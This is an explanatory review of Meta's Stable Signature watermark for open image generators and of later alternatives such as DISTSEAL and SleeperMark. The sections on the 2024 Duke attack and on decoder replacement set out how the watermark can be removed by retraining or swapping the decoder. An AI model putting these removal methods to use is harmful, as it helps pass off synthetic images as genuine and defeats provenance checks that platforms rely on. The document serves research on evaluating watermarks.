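# "Stable Signature is Unstable": how Meta's built-in image watermark was removed, and what followed

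## Meta's 2023 watermark built into the image decoder

An image watermark is a pattern in a picture that is too faint for people to notice but that software can find and read. Companies that run AI image generators add watermarks so that a platform or a newsroom can tell a synthetic picture from a photograph, and sometimes identify which model or customer made it. Watermarking is fairly simple when the generator stays on the company's own servers. It is much harder with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because whoever downloads it controls every step between the prompt and the finished picture.

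Stable Signature is a watermark for that harder case. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues at Meta and Inria, the French national institute for digital science, posted *The Stable Signature* in March 2023 and published it that year at ICCV, a large computer vision conference. They retrained part of an image generator so that every picture it makes carries a signature, a fixed string of 48 hidden bits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that further training of the same part removes the mark. A later survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), still describes Stable Signature as the most representative method of its kind.

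### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Signature applies to generators that first build an image in a compressed form, called a latent. The best known are latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a latent, and another, the decoder, turns a latent back into an image. In the generator that Fernandez and colleagues used, the latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64.

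To make a picture from a text prompt, the model starts with a latent full of random noise. A denoising network, guided by the prompt, predicts the noise in the latent and subtracts some of it. It repeats this step until the latent is clean, which took 50 steps in Meta's experiments. The decoder then converts the latent into pixels in one pass. The encoder isn't used in this process, but developers need it to train the model and users need it to edit existing pictures.

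Every picture therefore passes through the decoder, whatever the prompt. The decoder is also smaller than the denoising network, which has about ten times as many parameters in Stable Diffusion 2.1, according to Hu and colleagues. This makes the decoder the natural place to start for anyone who wants to change all of a model's output with little computation, whether to add a watermark or remove one.

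### Why a separate marking step fails

The original open release of Stable Diffusion used a post-hoc watermark, meaning that a separate routine altered the pixels after the model had generated the image. This method works well on a company's server, where users never touch the code. In an open release, the routine runs on the user's own machine, and Fernandez and colleagues pointed out that a user could disable Stable Diffusion's watermark by commenting out a single line. The model then produced the same images without the mark.

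Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Meta, write in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that post-hoc marking is the industry's method of choice because it is flexible and works with any model. They add that it still offers little or no security in open releases, again because one line of code can disable it.

Stable Signature is an in-model watermark. The generator's own weights produce the mark, so there is no separate marking step to delete. A user who removes the decoder to avoid the watermark needs another decoder to generate images.

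### The two stages of training

The first stage produces the watermark extractor, the network that reads hidden bits from an image. Fernandez and colleagues trained it together with a second network, an embedder, using a 2018 method called HiDDeN. The embedder takes a photograph and a random 48-bit message and adds a faint pattern to the photograph. A program then randomly crops, resizes or compresses the marked photograph, and the extractor tries to recover the message from the altered version. Over many rounds, this training produces a kind of pattern that the extractor can still read after these changes.

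The researchers then discarded the embedder. Because nobody would ever look at its pictures, they had dropped the parts of HiDDeN that keep the pattern invisible, which made the bits easier to recover and left room for a longer message. The random edits during training matter more. In a smaller trial with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained without JPEG compression read compressed images no better than chance, while one trained with it got 90% of the bits right. Both extractors read cropped images without trouble.

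In the second stage the extractor stays fixed and the decoder changes. The researchers chose one signature and took ordinary photographs. The encoder turned each photograph into a latent, and two decoders turned the latent back into a picture: the original one, and a copy in training. They adjusted the copy to make the following quantity small:

L = Lₘ + λLᵢ

Lₘ is the message loss. It measures how far the extractor's reading of the new picture is from the signature:

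Lₘ = −Σ ( sₖ log pₖ + (1 − sₖ) log(1 − pₖ) )

Here sₖ is bit k of the signature, pₖ is the extractor's estimate of the probability that this bit is a 1, and the sum runs over all 48 bits. If the bit is 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. Lowering Lₘ therefore trains the decoder to produce pictures from which the extractor reads the signature more confidently.

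If the decoder were trained only to make the mark legible, it could ruin the picture. The perceptual loss, Lᵢ, prevents this by comparing the new decoder's picture with the original decoder's picture from the same latent. It roughly matches human vision, so it penalizes a change in a smooth sky more than the same change in foliage. The number λ sets how much image quality counts relative to the legibility of the mark. After training, the decoder put nearly all of its changes in textured areas and left plain backgrounds alone.

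Adjusting the decoder's weights took fewer than 500 images and about one minute on a single graphics processor. This speed was part of the appeal, since a company could give every customer a copy with a different signature. But because the whole watermark consists of a small, quick adjustment to the weights, it might also be easy to remove by adjusting them again.

### The detection test

To check an image, a program runs the extractor, which outputs 48 bits, and counts how many match the signature. Cropping and compression usually change a few bits, so the program counts an image as watermarked if the number of matches reaches a set threshold, even if some bits are wrong.

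The threshold follows from what happens with images that never passed through the model. There each bit should agree with the signature only by luck, with probability one half, like a coin toss. On average 24 of the 48 bits match. The probability of 41 or more matches is

P(M ≥ 41) = (C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)) / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

where M is the number of matches and C(48,41) is the number of ways to pick 41 bits out of 48. This is the false positive rate, the probability that the test declares an unmarked image watermarked, and it comes to about 3 in 10 million. Meta's target was one in a million. A threshold of 40 would overshoot it, at about 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest that will do. Readers who go back to the 2023 paper will find a formula that counts only results above the threshold, although the rule flags results equal to it as well.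 Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, a doctoral thesis, gives the corrected version, and the figure of 41 agrees with that one.

False-positive rates this low matter because platforms handle so many images. In 2023, the best watermark-free detector known to Fernandez and colleagues caught half of the generated images and wrongly flagged about one real image in a hundred. They calculated that this would mean some 10 million false alarms a day on a platform that receives a billion images daily. At a false-positive rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, there would be about 310.

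The calculation assumes that the bits extracted from unmarked images behave like independent, fair coin tosses, and at first they did not. One of the 48 bits came out as a 1 on 95% of unmarked images. The researchers added a final step to the extractor, called whitening, which removes most of the bias and the correlations between bits. The figure for the most biased bit was then 68%. When they ran the extractor on 1.4 million ordinary photographs and compared the results with ten random signatures, the false positive rate closely followed the formula, and at the very lowest rates it was slightly better than predicted. This is good evidence about false alarms, but the test did not measure how many marked images escape detection after someone has tampered with them.

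The same counting can trace a picture to a customer if each customer's copy of the model has its own signature. More signatures make a chance match more likely, so the threshold rises to 44 with 1,000 customers. Extrapolating from tests with 1,000 models to 100,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues found that the method identified the right customer for 98% of unedited images and 40% of heavily edited ones, and never identified the wrong one.

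### Image quality and ordinary editing

The usual measure of a watermark's strength is bit accuracy, the share of extracted bits that match the signature. Chance gives 50%, and the threshold of 41 out of 48 corresponds to about 85%. Fernandez and colleagues measured it on pictures from a text-to-image model, and compared Stable Signature with post-hoc marks on the same kind of pictures, including HiDDeN and the mark from the original Stable Diffusion release. The combined edit in the last row crops away half of the picture, brightens the rest and compresses it.

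| Edit before reading | Stable Signature | HiDDeN, post-hoc | Stable Diffusion's original mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Crop to 10% of the picture | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Brightness doubled | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Combined edit | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Stable Diffusion's original mark was thus fragile as well as easy to switch off. HiDDeN did a little better than Stable Signature, although its output bits are not independent enough to support the same false positive calculation. Stable Signature is hardly more robust than a good post-hoc mark. Its advantage is that it is built into the model's weights, so the case for using it depends on how hard it is to remove from them.

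An average bit accuracy of 0.92 means about 44 correct bits. That is also the threshold if a platform wants only one false alarm in a billion, so a good part of the edited images will fall just short. Meta's detection rates at that setting were 99% without edits, 84% after the crop to a tenth and 65% after the combined edit. Strong JPEG compression alone lowered bit accuracy to 0.88. Some images, especially very uniform ones, hold the watermark poorly even before editing, and the extractor recovers nothing from a crop of blue sky.

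Two further measures concern the pictures themselves. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two versions of one image pixel by pixel:

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The result is in decibels, and a higher number means the pictures are more alike. Comparing pictures from the marked and unmarked decoders gave about 30 dB, which corresponds to a typical difference of 3% of the brightness range. That is low for a watermark, but the researchers argued that nobody outside the company would have the unmarked version to compare. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares sets of images by the statistics of features that a recognition network finds in them, and a lower number means the sets are more alike. Measured against real photographs, the watermarked model scored 19.6 and the original 19.9,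 so the watermark did no measurable harm to the output overall.

Image quality trades off against how accurately the watermark can be read. At the highest λ that Fernandez reports, PSNR was 31.4 dB and bit accuracy after the combined edit was 0.85, compared with 26.8 dB and 0.94 at the lowest.

### Meta's own attempts at removal

Besides testing ordinary edits such as cropping and compression, Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the mark deliberately, first from single pictures. General-purpose compression networks had to damage an image badly, to below 26 dB, before the recovered bits matched the signature little better than chance. An attacker with the unmarked version of the generator's own encoder and decoder could erase the signature and keep the picture above 29 dB, and an attacker with the extractor could do it with even less damage. The researchers advised keeping the extractor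 private. They considered access to the unmarked networks a strong assumption, because a company need not release its original generator. The assumption was weaker for their own test model, because open-source models already used the same encoder and decoder.

They then altered the model's weights. Rounding the decoder's weights to 4 bits left bit accuracy at 0.99, and deleting 60% of them left it at 0.95. The images deteriorated faster than the watermark. When two customers averaged the weights of their copies, the bits on which their signatures agreed remained and the others became random.

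The most relevant test was what they called model purification, further training meant to remove the watermark from a model. They repeated their own second stage on the marked decoder without the message loss, so that the training rewarded only image similarity, and tracked bit accuracy and PSNR on 1,000 photographs. Artifacts appeared in the pictures before the watermark was gone. They concluded that, in their experiments, it was hard to lower the bit accuracy much without spoiling the pictures.

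That conclusion is fair to the modest experiment, which shows that one method failed when the watermark's own designers tried it. The published results are for a version that measured likeness by plain squared error, which the team notes in an appendix to the same paper tends to make this kind of decoder blurry and prone to artifacts. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the choice of loss rather than from the signature being hard to remove from the decoder. The test could not settle whether a more careful attacker would succeed.

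### The October 2023 announcement

Meta was less guarded in public. Its blog post *Stable Signature* (6 October 2023) introduced the method as a solution for open-source image generators, which by one estimate had already produced more than 11 billion images. Meta wrote that users could easily delete the line of code that adds a post-hoc watermark, but that its method "closes the potential for removing the watermark" because the mark is part of the model itself. The post did not mention model purification or the image-level attacks that had worked. Meta did acknowledge that the method does not extend to generators without a latent stage, and so might not suit future technology.

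The post argued that the watermark survives fine-tuning, the further training by which people adapt a general model to their own purposes. Someone might train a model on a few photographs of a dog, for example, and then ask for pictures of that dog at the beach. Meta named three popular techniques, DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and ControlNet, and said that all of them act on the latent side of the model and do not change the decoder, which adds the watermark.

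This is correct and useful as a statement about ordinary users. People who adapt a model for their own purposes will not lose the mark by accident, because the popular techniques leave the decoder alone and most users have no reason to change it. But the protection depends on what users want, since the download includes the decoder's weights and anyone who wants to remove the signature can train the decoder directly. Meta's only evidence about deliberate removal was the purification test, which supported a much more cautious conclusion.

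### A contrary result from April 2023

There was already reason for doubt in April 2023, half a year before the blog post, when two researchers at the University of Waterloo reported on watermarks in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. *PTW* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) introduced a fast way to build a watermark into an already trained GAN and tested such watermarks against two kinds of attacker. The watermarks held up against an attacker who could only request images from the model, because every attack that removed a watermark also spoiled the image.

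The outcome was the reverse when the attacker had the weights. With 200 unmarked images, less than 0.3% of the generator's training data, an attacker could remove any of the watermarks tested on three StyleGAN-family generators. The extractor recovered between 40 and 49 bits more than chance before the attack, and fewer than five more than chance afterwards. The attack barely reduced image quality. FID rose from 5.4 to 5.47 for StyleGAN2, from 6.61 to 6.65 for StyleGAN3, and from 2.67 to 3.52 for StyleGAN-XL, the only sizeable change.

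Lukas and Kerschbaum concluded that watermarking could deter misuse when a provider keeps the model behind an interface, but could not be trusted once the parameters are public. Meta's paper does not cite their work. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since the watermarks differ and a GAN has no separate decoder like the one Stable Signature modifies. In both cases, however, the attacker has full control of the weights and a modest supply of clean images. Lukas and Kerschbaum noted that latent diffusion models were already available with public parameters, and left them to future work.

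## The 2024 attack and its measured results

Thirteen months after Lukas and Kerschbaum's result for GANs, Hu and colleagues at Duke University reported a similar result for a latent diffusion model in a paper dated 12 May 2024. They took a copy of Stable Diffusion whose decoder added a Stable Signature watermark to its images and trained the decoder further on ordinary images. Afterwards, a detector no longer found the watermark in most of the images the model generated.

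### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker in "Stable Signature is Unstable" has downloaded the watermarked model and can alter its weights. The attacker also has a collection of ordinary images without the watermark, which anyone can gather. The attacker does not have the watermark extractor, so cannot read the signature or check how much of it is left.

Meta's researchers advised keeping the watermark extractor private because some attacks do not work without it. Keeping it private gives no protection against this attack, because pictures without the watermark are enough to train the decoder, and the attacker does not need to know what the mark looks like.

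Hu and colleagues considered attackers who have both the encoder and the decoder, and attackers who have only the decoder. A company that wants its users to edit existing pictures has to release the encoder, which Stable Signature leaves unchanged. A company that offers only text-to-image generation could withhold it, which would leave attackers with no ready way to run the decoder in reverse.

### How further training removes the mark

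Each training example for a decoder pairs a latent with the image the decoder should produce from it. The attacker already has the images and needs a latent for each one.

This is easy with the encoder, which compresses a photograph into a latent. The marked decoder turns the latent back into roughly the same photograph plus the mark. The attacker then adjusts the decoder's weights to bring its output closer to the original photograph. Because the mark is in every output but not in the photographs, training reduces it along with the decoder's other errors.

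Without the encoder, the attacker has to search for each photograph's latent. The attacker decodes a trial latent, compares the result with the photograph, adjusts the latent to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. In Stable Diffusion, a latent holds only about 2% as many numbers as the picture, so even the best latent will not reproduce a photograph exactly, and the watermark can be part of the difference that remains. Once every photograph has a latent, the attacker trains the decoder as before.

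Meta's purification test had already trained the decoder this way, using latents from the encoder. Hu and colleagues added the case without an encoder and used a better loss.

Squared pixel error, the only loss in Meta's published result, blurs pictures. Suppose a latent does not record exactly where a strand of hair lies, so that a certain pixel should be black (0) half the time and white (1) the other half. A decoder that always outputs black or always outputs white has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that always outputs mid-gray has an error of 0.25. Training therefore favors gray, and the whole picture loses its fine texture. When Rebuffi and colleagues put a watermark into the decoder of another type of generator, its pictures also came out blurry without a perceptual term in the loss. They left that term out for a different decoder, so the problem depends partly on the network.

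The loss that Hu and colleagues used has three terms:

- The pixel term keeps colors and shapes where they belong.
- The perceptual term compares the two pictures by features that a recognition network finds in them, such as edges and textures. A gray haze then counts as a large error even where the average brightness is right.
- The adversarial term depends on an additional network, which learns to tell the decoder's pictures from real ones. The decoder's loss goes up when that network succeeds, and this pushes the decoder toward the sharp detail of a real photograph.

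The adversarial term may also help to remove the mark directly. The mark makes the decoder's pictures differ from real ones in a regular way, so the additional network could learn to detect it without any information about the signature. Developers use a similar combination of terms to train the decoders of latent diffusion models, so the attack is in effect a little more of the original training, on clean images.

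### The experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a single 48-bit signature. They took 4,000 training images from each of three datasets. They then generated pictures from 100 test prompts and ran the extractor on those pictures.

More than 94% of the pictures evaded detection. Bit accuracy was below 66%, compared with 99% for unedited pictures in Meta's own tests of Stable Signature and 50% expected by chance. FID stayed below 27.5. With only 100 pictures, the evasion rate is a little uncertain, since 95 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. Even at 89%, the watermark would be useless for checking a single picture.

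The 2024 attack removed the watermark without spoiling the images, whereas in Meta's purification test artifacts appeared before the watermark was gone. The two teams' figures can't be compared directly, because Fernandez and colleagues reported PSNR for photographs passed through the encoder and decoder, while Hu and colleagues reported FID for newly generated images. Even so, one successful method is enough to refute Meta's conclusion that the watermark is difficult to remove without spoiling the images.

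### The detection threshold

The detector in the Duke experiment flags a picture as watermarked if at least 77% of its bits match the signature, or if at most 23% do. The lower threshold catches an attacker who tries to evade detection by flipping every bit of the signature. A picture is just as unlikely to have nearly every bit wrong by chance as nearly every bit right. Meta's test uses only the upper threshold.

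Of 48 bits, 77% is 36.96, so a picture needs 37 matches or more, or else 11 or fewer. For an unmarked picture whose bits behave like fair coin tosses, the probability of one or the other is

P = 2 × (C(48,37) + C(48,38) + … + C(48,48)) / 2⁴⁸ = 2 × 31,278,197,839 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

This false positive rate, about 2.2 in 10,000, is more than double the paper's figure of 1 in 10,000, which roughly matches the rate for the upper limit alone. The table shows the rates for this threshold, the next one up, and the threshold of 41 that Meta used.

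| Matches needed | Share of the 48 bits | False positive rate, upper limit only | False positive rate, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 77% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| 38 | 79% | 0.3 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| 41 | 85% | 3.1 in 10 million | 6.2 in 10 million |

To keep the false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 with both limits, the detector would have to flag only images with at least 38 matches or at most 10. The error does not undermine the paper's conclusion, because a stricter detector would catch the same number of images or fewer. Every image that evaded the Duke detector had between 12 and 36 matches, so it would also evade Meta's threshold of 41. A real platform would need a threshold closer to Meta's, because at a rate of 2.2 in 10,000, a billion unmarked images a day would produce about 220,000 false alarms.

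The paper's written definition of the evasion rate is also backwards, since it describes the share of pictures that the detector catches. The bit accuracy shows that the reported rate is the share it misses. If 94% of the pictures had matched in at least 37 bits, the average accuracy would be at least 72%, and it was below 66%. The only exception would be if many pictures had nearly every bit inverted, but nothing in the training pushes the decoder toward the opposite of the signature.

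### What may be left of the signature

A bit accuracy of 66% is about 32 matches out of 48, well above the 24 expected by chance. This is weak evidence for a single picture, since an unmarked one reaches 32 matches about 1.5% of the time. Many pictures from the same model, taken together, might still identify it. Hu and colleagues do not test this, so it is an inference from their figures.

Suppose a platform pools the bits from ten pictures posted by one account, 480 in all. By chance, about 240 should match the watermark, with a standard deviation of about 11. At 66% accuracy, 317 would match, seven standard deviations above chance. If the bits of unmarked pictures really behaved like fair coin flips, ten pictures would be more than enough to identify the source model.

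The extractor's bits don't quite behave like coin tosses on unmarked images. Even after whitening, some bits still favored one value, and this bias does not average out when many images are pooled. Suppose a signature happens to match 52% of the bits in unmarked images. Over ten images the excess is less than one standard deviation, too small to notice, but over 1,000 it is almost nine, and the coin-toss formula would wrongly identify the source with near certainty.

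A platform would therefore have to compare the pooled result with pictures from generators that never carried the watermark. The comparison could show that part of the 66% is bias, so that less of the signature survives than the figure suggests. The platform would also need a reason to group the pictures, such as a shared account. Pooling might help an investigator with a large batch of images from one source, but it can't restore the single-image check that Meta designed the watermark for.

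### How good the pictures remain

The evidence on image quality is weaker than the evidence on removal. FID summarizes each set of images by the averages of certain features and by how the features vary together:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ list the average feature values of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables showing how each pair of features varies together, and Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The usual recognition network produces 2,048 features, so each table has about two million distinct entries. A hundred pictures are far too few to estimate that many numbers well. Meta's researchers used 5,000 images to compare watermarking methods, and Rebuffi and colleagues used 50,000.

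Small samples usually raise FID, so 27.5 may overstate how much the pictures changed and can't be compared directly with the 19.6 that Meta reported for the watermarked model. FID also describes a whole set of images, so bad artifacts in a few of them can leave it almost unchanged. The figure is good evidence that the attack did not wreck the model's output, but it can't establish how close the pictures are to what the model made before.

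### Cost and scope

With the encoder, the attack took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Without the encoder, the attack took 8,778 minutes, or about six days, and nearly all of the extra time went into the search for latents. Withholding the encoder therefore makes the attack about 600 times slower. This is a real obstacle for casual users but a small one for anyone with a motive, because an attacker has to run the attack only once and can then generate any number of pictures. More processors would also shorten the search, since it treats each image separately. Four would take about a day and a half if the work divides evenly.

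The mark can also be removed from finished pictures, but each one has to be processed. Meta's best attack of this kind without the extractor used the generator's unmarked encoder and decoder. It did less damage than the reported 29 dB suggests. Fernandez explains that the attacked picture was compared with the one the original generator would have made, and that the watermarked picture already differs from that one by 30 dB, so no attack could score higher. Measured against the watermarked picture, the results would be 2 to 3 dB better. This may be the simpler method for someone who has those networks and wants to clean a few pictures. The Duke attack needs only the marked model, and none of the pictures the altered model makes afterwards has a readable mark.

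Hu and colleagues tested one generator and one watermark. Their method doesn't depend on which 48 bits the signature contains, so it would very probably remove other Stable Signature watermarks from the same model. It is less certain to work on other decoders. Rebuffi and colleagues found it much harder to train a watermark into one decoder than into another, and decoders may differ as much in how easily a watermark can be removed. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also a slightly artificial target, because its unwatermarked decoder is public and a user could put it back. In the experiment, it stands in for a model whose maker has released only the watermarked version.

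### Publication and Meta's response

The paper seems to have remained a preprint. The *Yuepeng Hu* page in the bibliography database dblp, last updated in June 2025, lists it only as a preprint, although another watermark attack by the same four authors appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. No other group seems to have published a direct replication, but *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) proposes a related attack that uses a substitute for the secret extractor to train the generator to carry a different message.

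The closest thing to a reply from Meta is a footnote in the January 2025 doctoral thesis of Fernandez, Stable Signature's first author. He repeats the 2023 finding that purification is difficult without damaging the images, then adds that Hu and colleagues had since removed the watermark by more sophisticated training "without compromising much the image quality". He does not dispute their figures or add measurements of his own. This is stronger support for their result than a conference acceptance would have been, because Fernandez was the person best placed to find a fault in the experiment.

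In January 2026, Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta acknowledged that watermarks can still be removed, but they did not cite the Duke paper. They recommended placing the watermark in the decoder when a developer needs "stronger persistence against fine-tuning attacks", reasoning that changes to the rest of the generator leave the decoder untouched. That reasoning does not apply to the Duke attack, which trains the decoder itself.

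## Later watermarks for open image models, 2024 to 2026

In July 2025 a second team showed that further training weakens this kind of watermark. Wu, Tang and colleagues, most of them at Queen's University in Canada, did not cite the Duke paper and used a different method. In *When There Is No Decoder*, they retrained a watermarked Stable Diffusion model to carry a new message in place of its signature. They had no access to the real extractor, so they built a substitute to check whether the new message could be read.

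In the best settings, the real extractor then recovered 65% to 68% of the signature, about as much as after the Duke attack. This is about 31 to 33 of the 48 bits, below both the Duke detector's threshold of 37 and Meta's of 41. The abstract gives 48%, which must come from a separate attack that blurs finished pictures, because no retrained model got below 63%. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reported the same weakness in August 2024, but it seems to be an earlier version of the same work and adds no independent evidence.

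A message written for the stand-in interferes with the real extractor only if the two process images similarly. Wu and colleagues tested this by varying the stand-in's depth. A stand-in half as deep as the real extractor left bit accuracy at 89%, while one of the same depth lowered it to 68%. They concluded that the attack succeeds only when the depths closely match. Their figures fit this poorly, since a somewhat deeper stand-in lowered bit accuracy the most, to 64%.

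They also write that image quality did not noticeably suffer, but FID was about 43 in the two most effective of these runs and 14 in the two least effective. The samples were probably very small. When they changed the length of the new message, bit accuracy varied between 65% and 85% with no clear pattern, and all nine averages are exact multiples of 1/480, which is what ten images of 48 bits each would give. The paper is decent evidence that a second method can work, but only weakly supports conclusions about what makes it work.

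Three defenses read several noisy copies of a picture and combine the results, for example by a majority vote on each bit. This can correct random reading errors but can't recover a signature that the model no longer embeds, so the defenses helped little. They raised bit accuracy by less than three percentage points in the settings where the attack worked best.

### Replacing the decoder

Someone who wants to avoid a decoder watermark may not need to train anything. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, not the latents, so any unmarked decoder that accepts the same kind of latent will turn them into images without the watermark.

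IMATAG, a watermarking company, offers a decoder for Stable Diffusion XL that carries a mark made with the Stable Signature procedure. Users can easily load it in place of the original decoder, and can just as easily switch back. In *AngelFingerprint*, Kung, Waseda and colleagues (2026) count Stable Signature as only partly hidden from someone who inspects the model, because the changes to the decoder are "easy to detect and replace".

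In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three alternative decoders that anyone can download, and found Stable Signature highly vulnerable. It was also highly vulnerable when they trained the marked decoder further on ordinary images, as in Meta's purification test but with only a perceptual loss. These tests are the closest thing to an independent confirmation of the Duke result, although the comparison covers only bit accuracy, not picture quality.

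Stable Diffusion's original decoder is public, so a watermark added to the decoder marks only images from users who don't switch to the original. The method can be more useful for a new model whose provider never releases an unmarked decoder. The provider would also have to avoid building the model on an existing public encoder and decoder, as developers sometimes do to save work.

### Marking the latent instead

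The natural response is to put the mark in the latent, so that it reaches the picture whichever decoder the user chooses. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to do this. It adds a fixed pattern to the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, and trains a small detector to recognize traces of that pattern in the finished picture. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it detected 99.8% of marked pictures on average across unedited and edited versions, compared with 90.9% for Stable Signature, at a fairly loose false positive rate of 1%.

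This method suits a company that runs the model on its own servers. In an open release, the user's machine generates the starting noise, so the user can leave the pattern out. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to noise-based watermarks in general.

A mark for an open model therefore has to be in the weights of the network that produces the latent, which in a diffusion model is the denoising network. Moving the mark there gives up Stable Signature's main advantage, which is that ordinary users are less likely to retrain the part that holds the mark. The denoising network is the part they retrain most often.

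### DISTSEAL: one watermark, two places to put it

The clearest comparison of the two locations comes from Meta's DISTSEAL, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced in January 2026. The method first trains a watermark for latents, then trains either the latent generator or the decoder to produce it. They tried it on a diffusion model and on an autoregressive model, which generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text.

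The first stage resembles Stable Signature's, but the embedder alters the latent and not the pixels:

z′ = z + εW(z, m)

Here z is the original latent, m is a 64-bit message, W is the embedder and ε sets the strength of the mark. The decoder turns z′ into a picture. The rest of training is much like Stable Signature's, except that it also penalizes marked pictures that another network can distinguish from real ones. Making the pattern depend on the picture improves accuracy. For the diffusion model, average bit accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 91.8% for a version that used the same pattern for every picture.

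The second stage is distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the results of another. To put the mark in the latent generator, the researchers continued its normal training with marked latents as the targets, all carrying the same message. To put it in the decoder, they trained a copy, D, to make the marked picture from the unmarked latent, by lowering

L = R(D₀(z′), D(z)) + αLₘ

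R measures the difference between the original decoder D₀'s picture from the marked latent and the new decoder's picture from the unmarked one. Lₘ is a message loss like Stable Signature's, weighted by α. Unlike Stable Signature, this method also trains the decoder to match an example of the marked picture.

This made the mark more robust. After a combination of compression, cropping and darkening, DISTSEAL's bit accuracy was 91%, while the same decoder trained with Stable Signature's loss reached at most 78%. Marks designed in pixel space were much harder to train into the decoder. With α at zero, the diffusion model's decoder reproduced the latent mark with 94.4% bit accuracy, but a pixel mark with only 51.4%, barely above chance. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the pixel mark consists of fine detail that the decoder can't easily reproduce.

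The next table gives their main results. The average covers unedited pictures and many kinds of edits.

| Model | Location of the mark | Average bit accuracy | After combined edits | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Latent generator | 94.78% | 83.37% | 10.90 |
| Diffusion | Decoder | 96.77% | 91.34% | 11.48 |
| Autoregressive | Latent generator | 89.13% | 77.30% | 3.32 |
| Autoregressive | Decoder | 90.57% | 69.77% | 3.62 |

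The diffusion model without a watermark had an FID of 10.66, so neither watermark location harmed image quality much. By the coin-toss calculation, a 64-bit signature needs 51 matching bits, or 80%, to keep the false alarm rate below one in a million. After the combined edits, the average match still meets this threshold for both versions of the diffusion model, but not for either version of the autoregressive model.

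### The trade-off between the two locations

According to Rebuffi and colleagues, a mark in the latent generator is simpler to train, gives slightly better pictures and survives changes to the decoder, but fades when someone fine-tunes the generator. A mark in the decoder is unaffected by changes to the generator, but is lost if the user replaces the decoder. They recommend marking the latent generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, as is the case for Stable Diffusion and anything built on its decoder.

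They measured the fading with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of weights added to the model. They used only 50 unmarked images of a single kind of object. Light training left bit accuracy at 82% in the diffusion model and 76% in the autoregressive one. Heavier training reduced these figures to about 70% and 65%, well below the 80% that detection would need. The mark fades because fine-tuning on unmarked images trains the model to produce unmarked latents, which reverses the distillation that put the mark there. The fine-tuning in this test was not meant to remove the mark, so an ordinary user who adapts the model to a favorite subject could erase it by accident.

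There is less evidence that the mark survives a change of decoder. The researchers tested this only on the autoregressive model, using two retrained versions of its decoder that three of the researchers had helped make for an earlier project. Bit accuracy on unedited pictures rose from about 95% to 96%. There is good reason to expect the same of other decoders, because the mark is already in the latent, but a decoder built to filter out the mark would be a harder test.

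Rebuffi and colleagues report no deliberate attempt to remove the watermark for the decoder version. Their conclusion cites a "Section 6.3" for a demonstration of removal, but the paper has no such section. The attack by Hu and colleagues would probably work here too, since nothing in DISTSEAL's training makes the mark resist it. A stronger mark might take longer to remove, but no one has published a measurement of this.

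### Watermarks designed to survive fine-tuning

SleeperMark, which Wang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, addresses the fading. Its denoising network adds the watermark only when a prompt starts with a secret trigger, a rare string of characters. The trigger makes the network shift the latent by a fixed pattern that encodes 48 bits. For prompts without the trigger, the network is trained to match the original model's output.

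The trigger always adds the same pattern, whatever the rest of the prompt describes. Wang and colleagues reason that the network therefore learns the mark separately from its knowledge of what things look like. Learning a new style or subject would then disturb the mark less. They compared the mark with two earlier ones in the denoising network. AquaLoRA hides a message in every picture, and WatermarkDM makes the model produce a particular image in response to a trigger. The table shows how often each mark was still detectable after further training, at a false positive rate of one in a million.

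| Further training | SleeperMark | AquaLoRA | WatermarkDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drawing style (LoRA), 2,000 steps | 98–99% | 0% | 0% |
| New subject (DreamBooth), 1,000 steps | 93% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Control by outlines (ControlNet), 20,000 steps | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining or replacing the decoder hardly affected SleeperMark either. These are strong results against ordinary adaptation, the threat it was designed for, in which someone fine-tunes a company's model and sells the result. The owner can then send the suspect service prompts containing the trigger and look for the signature in the pictures.

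SleeperMark proves who owns a model, but it can't show where a picture came from, because pictures made from ordinary prompts carry no mark for a platform to detect. It therefore doesn't replace Stable Signature, which marks every picture the model makes. Xie, Min and colleagues (2025), in *RoMa*, also designed a watermark to withstand fine-tuning and protect ownership of the model.

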